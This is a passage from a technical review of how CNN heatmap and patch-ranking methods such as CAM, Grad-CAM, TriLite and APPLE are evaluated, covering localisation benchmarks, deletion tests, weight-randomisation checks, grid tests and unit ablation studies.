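| GenPromp (2023) | Image generator (Stable Diffusion) with a CNN classifier | 98.0% | 75.0% |
| TriLite | Transformer trained on ImageNet labels | 95.1% | 71.7% |
| TriLite | Transformer trained without labels (DINOv2) | 98.5% | 77.9% |

BAS is the strongest purely CNN-based method in the comparison. It performs about as well as TriLite when TriLite's transformer is trained on ImageNet labels. TriLite leads by about 6 points on ImageNet only when it uses DINOv2, so the lead probably comes more from the pretraining than from the transformer design or what TriLite adds to it. The methods were not all tuned the same way, which is a reason for caution, especially about the large gap between CAM and BAS.

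TriLite's lead over CNNs is smaller when measured with outlines instead of boxes. On OpenImages, Sabaghi and Oramas report a PxAP of 73.3% for TriLite, 72.1% for F-CAM (which adds a trained decoder to a CNN), 66.9% for BAS and 58.0% for CAM.

Like SCDA, TriLite is limited because its map does not depend on the class. It can merge several apples into one region, and when a photograph shows several kinds of object, nothing in the method controls which one it marks. A high score on photographs with one main object therefore does not show that TriLite can replace CAM for locating the evidence for a particular class.

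### A fair test of ranked patches

Choe and colleagues' measures could also show whether ranked patches cover more of an object than CAM does. Both methods should run on the same trained network, such as Choe and colleagues' version of VGG-16, which ends in GAP. It allows exact CAM maps and still has the layers that APPLE uses. A second run could compare APPLE with Grad-CAM on an unmodified VGG-16.

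The photographs should have object outlines, because an accurate method can score badly against boxes. Sabaghi and Oramas found that when a branch crosses a bird, TriLite's map correctly leaves out the branch and breaks into pieces, so a box around one piece is too small. A set of small patches would have this problem more often. The OpenImages collection has 2,500 photographs with outlines for tuning and 5,000 for testing.

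APPLE's output would first have to be converted into a map with a value for every pixel. One way is to replace each unit's score by its rank within its layer, so that layers with larger activations don't dominate, and then give each pixel the best rank among the patches that cover it. Adding the ranks instead would favour places where many patches overlap. The tuning photographs could be used to choose between these rules and to select the layers. CAM's settings should be tuned with the same number of trials.

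Fifteen patches are too few for a full comparison. Suppose they cover 10% of a photograph, 80% of that area lies on the object, and the object fills a quarter of the photograph. The precision is then 0.8 and the recall 0.32. All the remaining pixels have a value of zero, so the next cut-off includes the whole photograph, with a precision of 0.25 and a recall of 1. PxAP is 0.8 × 0.32 + 0.25 × 0.68 = 0.43, which is low for patches that lie mostly on the object. Continuing down the ranking to hundreds of units per layer would fill in the rest of the precision-recall curve.

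The main result should be the whole precision-recall curve. Konam and colleagues' claim would hold up if the patches reached higher recall than CAM at the same precision. Researchers should also fill in the outline around all the patches and score that area as a separate method.

Several controls would help explain the result:

- **A blob at the centre** would show how much the position of the objects in the photographs contributes.
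- **Random active units** from the same layers would show whether the ranking adds anything.
- **The sum of all channels** in layers 5 to 7, as in SCDA, would show whether single units are worth picking out.
- **LayerCAM maps** from the same layers would show how much the class adds at that depth.

The test also needs photographs with two kinds of object. These would have to come from a dataset such as PASCAL VOC, because Choe and colleagues removed images with several labels from their OpenImages collection. Each method would have to locate first one object and then the other, which APPLE cannot do because its ranking does not depend on the class.

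## Does the marked region show what the network used?

A network can rely on the background to classify an object, so a map that outlines the object well may not show what the network used, and an accurate map can fall mostly outside the object. To find out whether a map is accurate, researchers have to alter the photograph or the network and check how the class score and the marked region change.

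### Deleting or keeping the marked region

Eshghi and colleagues describe several tests of this kind. The deletion test covers pixels in order, starting with the highest-valued, and measures how fast the network's confidence falls. The insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and restores pixels in the same order, so a fast rise in confidence is good. A third measure, average drop, is how much confidence falls when only the marked region is kept.

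For CAM on a network with GAP, part of the result is known in advance, because setting every activation at one position of the last layer to zero lowers the class score by exactly the map's value there. The table shows this for the two-channel example.

| Cells set to zero | "Bear" score | "Dog" score | Probability of "bear" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 3.5 | 98.9% |
| Top left | 3 | 6 | 4.7% |
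| Both bottom cells | 5 | −2.5 | 99.9% |

The bottom cells contribute 3 to the "bear" score and 6 to the "dog" score, so deleting them lowers the "bear" score but raises the probability of "bear". A deletion test can therefore give opposite results for the same cells, depending on whether it measures the class score or the probability.

The effect of deleting pixels is less predictable, because one pixel affects many positions and a photograph with a hole in it looks unlike the training data. Bersch and colleagues found that blanking out only the background lowered accuracy. Covering a random region of the same size gives some idea of how much of any drop is due to the hole itself.

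Deleting a region also tests something different from keeping only that region. If a bear's head and its body are each enough for the label, covering the head changes the output little, and so does covering everything else. The first test correctly shows that the head is not necessary, and the second that it is sufficient.

According to Eshghi and colleagues, there was no standard way in August 2026 to measure either the faithfulness of CNN heatmaps or their localisation. *Rethinking Feature Attribution*, a doctoral thesis from Munich, reports that the tests give conflicting results.

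### The masking test for APPLE

Konam and colleagues proposed a deletion test in their conclusion, which would block out the important patches and check whether importance correlates with the change in class score. They meant it to replace judging the patches by eye, but they did not run it, and neither had Lengerich and colleagues the year before. It is unclear whether anyone has run it since.

A layer 7 patch has nearly three times the area of a layer 5 patch, so covering it will usually lower the score more, whatever its rank. The correlation should therefore be calculated separately for each layer. Five patches on the same nose would each lower the score by nearly the same amount, so they amount to one observation. The test should also require that covering the ranked patches lowers the score more than covering patches from random active units, and more than covering an equal area chosen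 by Grad-CAM.

Blocking a patch tests whether its pixels affect the score, but not whether the unit APPLE used to find the patch does. A patch on the bear's nose may matter a great deal because other units respond to the nose, even if the ranked unit has no effect on the score. Testing the unit itself means setting its activation to zero.

### Randomising the weights

Adebayo and colleagues proposed a different check in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a network's trained weights with random ones and checked whether the map changed. A map that stays the same can't be explaining what the network learned. *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, 2024) reports that the check exposed some methods whose maps depended on neither the model nor the data, and that Grad-CAM passed.

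For the original CAM, the effect of randomising the classifier follows from the formula. In the two-channel example, the "bear" map has 5 at the top left and 1.5 in each bottom cell. Changing the trained weights of 1 and 0.5 to random weights of −1 and 2 changes those values to −5 and 6.

APPLE's activation measures would fail the same check. The activations in layers 5 to 7 depend only on the first seven layers, which hold about 1.7 million of VGG-16's 138 million weights. Randomising all the other weights, nearly 99% of the network, would not change which 15 units the activation sum selects. The deconvnet works back from those units towards the pixels, so the patches would also stay the same, and the separate classifier would give them the same names. APPLE would therefore produce the same explanation for a "polar bear" answer as before, even though the network's answers would now be meaningless.

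The weight measures do slightly better, because the score of a layer 7 unit uses the weights of layer 8, but nothing beyond layer 8 affects it. Of the measures the Carnegie Mellon teams tried, only the activation-output correlation of Lengerich and colleagues uses the network's output, so randomising the final layers would change only that measure.

APPLE's ranking gives no information about whether the later layers of the trained network rely on the units it selects, though they may well do so.

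### Grids in which only one photograph can matter

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, built tests in which the correct region is known from the network's wiring. They joined four photographs into a 2 × 2 grid, using only photographs that the network had classified with at least 99% confidence. A method then draws a map for the class in one cell, and its score is the share of the map's positive values that fall in that cell:

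*L<sub>i</sub>* = (sum of positive values in cell *i*) / (sum of positive values in the whole grid)

A perfect map scores 1 and a uniform one scores 0.25. The tests differ in how much of the grid can affect the class score.

| Test | What can affect the score for a cell's class |
|---|---|
| GridPG | All four photographs |
| DiPart | The cell, and any neighbouring pixels within the receptive fields of its positions |
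| DiFull | The cell alone |

GridPG, an older test, can penalize a faithful map. If two cells show different breeds of dog, the features of one dog can raise the score of the other breed, so a map that correctly marks both dogs loses points. To remove this weakness, Rao and colleagues pass each photograph in DiFull through the convolutional layers separately and give it its own classifier at the end, so a mark outside the cell being explained is certainly wrong. They also put the same class in the top-left and bottom-right cells to catch methods that mark anything resembling the class, whether or not the network used it.

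Grad-CAM's formula makes this error possible. The gradients for the top-left classifier are zero outside its cell, but Grad-CAM averages them over the grid to get one weight per channel and applies that weight everywhere. If the two photographs of the same class activate the channels equally and the other two cells stay blank, the map is split evenly between the two photographs and scores 0.5. Applying the class weights only at the positions the classifier uses, as in the derivation of CAM, would give a score of 1.

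APPLE can't do better than chance in any of these tests. Its ranking ignores the class, so it selects the same patches whichever cell is being tested. The shares of those patches in the four cells add up to 1, so the average score is exactly 0.25, the same as for a uniform map. This would be compatible with the patch hit rate of 0.93, because every patch could lie on one of the four animals.

Rao and colleagues also argue that comparisons between methods are usually unfair. Grad-CAM normally explains only the part of the network after the last convolutional layer, which is much easier than explaining the whole network. They therefore ran each method at the input, at a middle layer and at the last convolutional layer of VGG-11 and ResNet-18. Some differences between methods essentially vanished when they were compared at the same layer. Comparing APPLE at layer 7 with CAM at the end of the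 network would have this problem, because CAM might win only because of the depth of its layer.

### Is a strongly active unit an important one?

The most direct way to find out whether a unit matters is to remove it. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, set whole channels to zero, one at a time, and measured the damage to the network's performance on test images. They compared the damage with each channel's class selectivity:

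selectivity = (*μ*<sub>max</sub> − *μ*<sub>rest</sub>) / (*μ*<sub>max</sub> + *μ*<sub>rest</sub>)

Here *μ*<sub>max</sub> is the channel's mean activation for the class that activates it most, and *μ*<sub>rest</sub> is its mean over all other classes. A channel that averages 6 for polar bears and 2 for all other classes has a selectivity of 0.5.

Channels that respond selectively to one class, such as a "polar bear channel", were not especially important in three networks. In a CNN trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between selectivity and importance was −0.428, so the more selective channels tended to matter less. In a small fully connected network for handwritten digits, the correlation was 0.095, close to zero. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, removing selective channels did no more harm than removing others.

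Bolei Zhou, the first author of the CAM paper, objected that overall accuracy is the wrong measure. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), Zhou, Sun and colleagues removed channels from AlexNet and ResNet-18 and measured accuracy for each class separately. One channel in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of places responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points for youth hostels and 15 points for bedrooms. Removing a channel that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy for the waterfall class by 50 points.

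For more than half of the channels in that layer, removing the channel lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Some of these drops are probably due to chance, since the largest drop among 365 classes will often be big even if the channel matters little. Removing several channels at once gives clearer evidence. Removing the five that mattered most to a class lowered its accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random channels made almost no difference.

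The two sets of results are compatible. Zhou, Sun and colleagues confirmed that a channel's selectivity is a poor predictor of its effect on overall accuracy, but they found that it predicts well the largest drop in accuracy for any single class.

Neither team ranked channels by the size of their activations in one photograph, as APPLE does, so neither result is a direct test of it. The closest evidence is still that of Molchanov and colleagues, who found only a moderate correlation in VGG-16 between a channel's mean activation and the effect of removing it. The 2018 experiments also show that a channel's importance depends on the class. If the bed channel is strongly active in a photograph of a furniture shop, an activation sum ranks it highly, even though it might support the wrong answer.

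Zhou, Sun and colleagues also tested two attributes that resemble other measures from the APPLE work:

- **Correlation with a class.** The correlation between a channel's activation and the probability of a class, calculated over many photographs, was a strong predictor of the largest loss in a class. The measure that Lengerich and colleagues proposed is similar, but it uses noisy copies of one photograph and so covers much less variation.
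- **Size of the weights.** The sum of a channel's weights, ignoring their signs, predicted both the overall loss and the largest loss in a class. APPLE's weight sum keeps the signs.

The result for weights may not hold for VGG-16. The published correlations come from AlexNet, and Molchanov and colleagues had also found that incoming weights predicted importance well in AlexNet but badly in VGG-16. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports that a unit's incoming weights indicate its importance, but how well they do so seems to vary between networks.

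Leavitt and Morcos (2020) point out in *Selectivity considered harmful* that removing single units can also mislead when several units carry the same information. If two channels both detect the bear's nose and either is enough, removing only one changes nothing, so each looks unimportant. Removing groups of channels, as in the experiment with sets of five and ten, partly solves this problem.

In *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, Leino, Sen and colleagues select units by their influence on a chosen quantity, such as one class score, and then interpret what those units represent. APPLE's last two steps, finding the patch and naming it, could follow such a ranking without change.

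### Maps that mark what the network cannot see

To test CAM-style maps against a region that certainly had no effect, Taimeskhanov and colleagues built a network like VGG-16 but without the last pooling layer, so its final grid had 14 × 14 positions. They fixed at zero all the weights connecting the bottom nine rows of this grid to the first fully connected layer. The remaining five rows depend only on the top 170 rows of pixels, so the bottom 54 rows, 24% of the image, cannot affect the output. The network still reached 66.5% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 71.5% for the same network without this restriction.

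For the test, they made 100 images by joining the upper part of one animal photograph to the lower part of another from the same class. They also generated 100 pictures of one animal stacked on top of another of the same kind. In both sets, the lower animal lies mostly in the part of the image that the network can't see, so a map that outlined both animals perfectly would be wrong about the lower one.

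The measure squares the map's values, sums them over the unseen part, divides by the same sum over the whole map, and takes the square root. A uniform map would score 49 out of 100.

| Method | Joined photographs | Generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Grad-CAM scores well below a uniform map, but its score should be zero. It is higher because Grad-CAM averages gradients, a step Draelos and Carin had criticised, and so applies a channel's weight from the visible rows to the blocked ones too. HiResCAM avoids this because it does not average, and the gradients in the blocked rows are zero.

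Eigen-CAM did worst. It shows the main pattern in the activations without using the class, so of the methods tested it is the most like APPLE. APPLE would presumably do no better, because the blocked weights come after the layers it ranks and don't affect their activations.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove that in a small network with random weights and a blocked lower half, Grad-CAM's expected value is positive wherever the image is not black. This proof is much weaker evidence than the experiment with the trained network. With random weights, the sum over the channels is as likely to be negative as positive, and Grad-CAM's final ReLU sets negative sums to zero, so the average has to be positive.

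#### What this means for the original CAM

This fault can occur only when the classifier treats positions differently. With GAP, the classifier uses every position in the last layer and applies the same weights to each, so the original CAM can't mark a position there that the classifier ignores. Taimeskhanov and colleagues did not test the original CAM.

In their network, however, the map omitted pixels that could affect the class score, a limit that CAM shares. HiResCAM's map was always blank below row 88 of the image, although the pixels from there down to row 170, more than a third of the image, could affect the output. The map draws the lowest row of positions that the classifier reads around pixel row 72, but the receptive fields of those positions extend almost 100 rows further down.

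Even if we use the rough estimate of 106 pixels for the effective receptive field in VGG-16's last layer, pixels out to about row 125 would have a noticeable influence. A CAM map has the same offset between where a value is drawn and the pixels it depends on.

### Networks whose patches add up to the answer

One way to reduce this offset is to keep the network's receptive fields small through the last layer. Each position in that layer then depends on one small patch, and the class score is an average over the positions, so the map shows how much each patch contributed.

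In 2019, Brendel and Bethge built BagNets by replacing most of the 3 × 3 filters in a ResNet-50 with 1 × 1 filters, which do not widen the receptive field. With patches of 33 × 33 pixels, a BagNet had the right class among its top five for 87.6% of ImageNet photographs. *Localizing Interpretable Multi-scale informative Patches Derived from Media Classification Task* (Yang, An and colleagues, 2020) reports 91.0% for an ordinary ResNet-50, so the BagNet's accuracy is somewhere around 3 or 4 points lower.

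Yang and colleagues' network, AnchorNet, uses larger patches. It has three branches, with receptive fields of 63, 95 and 111 pixels, and selects patches from the branch that suits the image. For comparison, they give ResNet-50's receptive field as 443 pixels, about twice the width of the image. AnchorNet omits the border of zeros that other networks add, so every patch lies entirely inside the image.

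The 2020 paper reports how well other networks perform when they receive only AnchorNet's patches, which takes about half the computation. It does not give AnchorNet's own accuracy on photographs.

| Network | Accuracy, whole photograph | Accuracy, AnchorNet's patches |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 72.6% | 71.1% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 75.7% | 74.1% |
| DenseNet-169 | 74.8% | 71.5% |

The patches evidently contain most of the information needed for the label. Yang and colleagues also blacked out the selected patches and classified what was left, a test close to the one Konam and colleagues had proposed for APPLE. Accuracy fell further than when they blacked out the patches selected by Saccader, an earlier network, particularly when the covered area was small. But a ResNet-50 did the classifying, so the test measures whether the patches are informative in general, not whether AnchorNet relied on them.

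Accuracy on selected patches also needs a baseline, such as accuracy on random patches. Yang, An and Xu (2022), in *Localizing Semantic Patches for Accelerating Image Classification*, simplified AnchorNet to a single receptive field of 95 pixels and used the CAM formula to choose the patches. A ResNet-50 reached 71.6% accuracy with one selected patch, compared with 58.5% with one random patch. With five patches the gap was smaller, at 75.7% compared with 70.8%. Evidence for the class is spread so widely over most photographs that even random patches contain much of it.

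The claim that AnchorNet's patches are independent of one another is too strong for the 2020 version. Many of its layers include a squeeze-and-excitation block, which averages each channel over the whole image and uses the averages to rescale the channels. Its attention branch also compares all positions before it weights them. Either one can let a change in one corner of the photograph alter the value of a patch in the opposite corner. A version with fully independent patches would have to leave both parts out, which would probably reduce accuracy further.

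Even then, the sum would be exact only for patches, not for individual pixels. The 2022 network has 289 patches, each offset 8 pixels from the next. The central patch overlaps all the others, so blacking it out changes all 289 values. To find out how the network would classify the image without the bear's head, someone still has to cover the head and run the network again.
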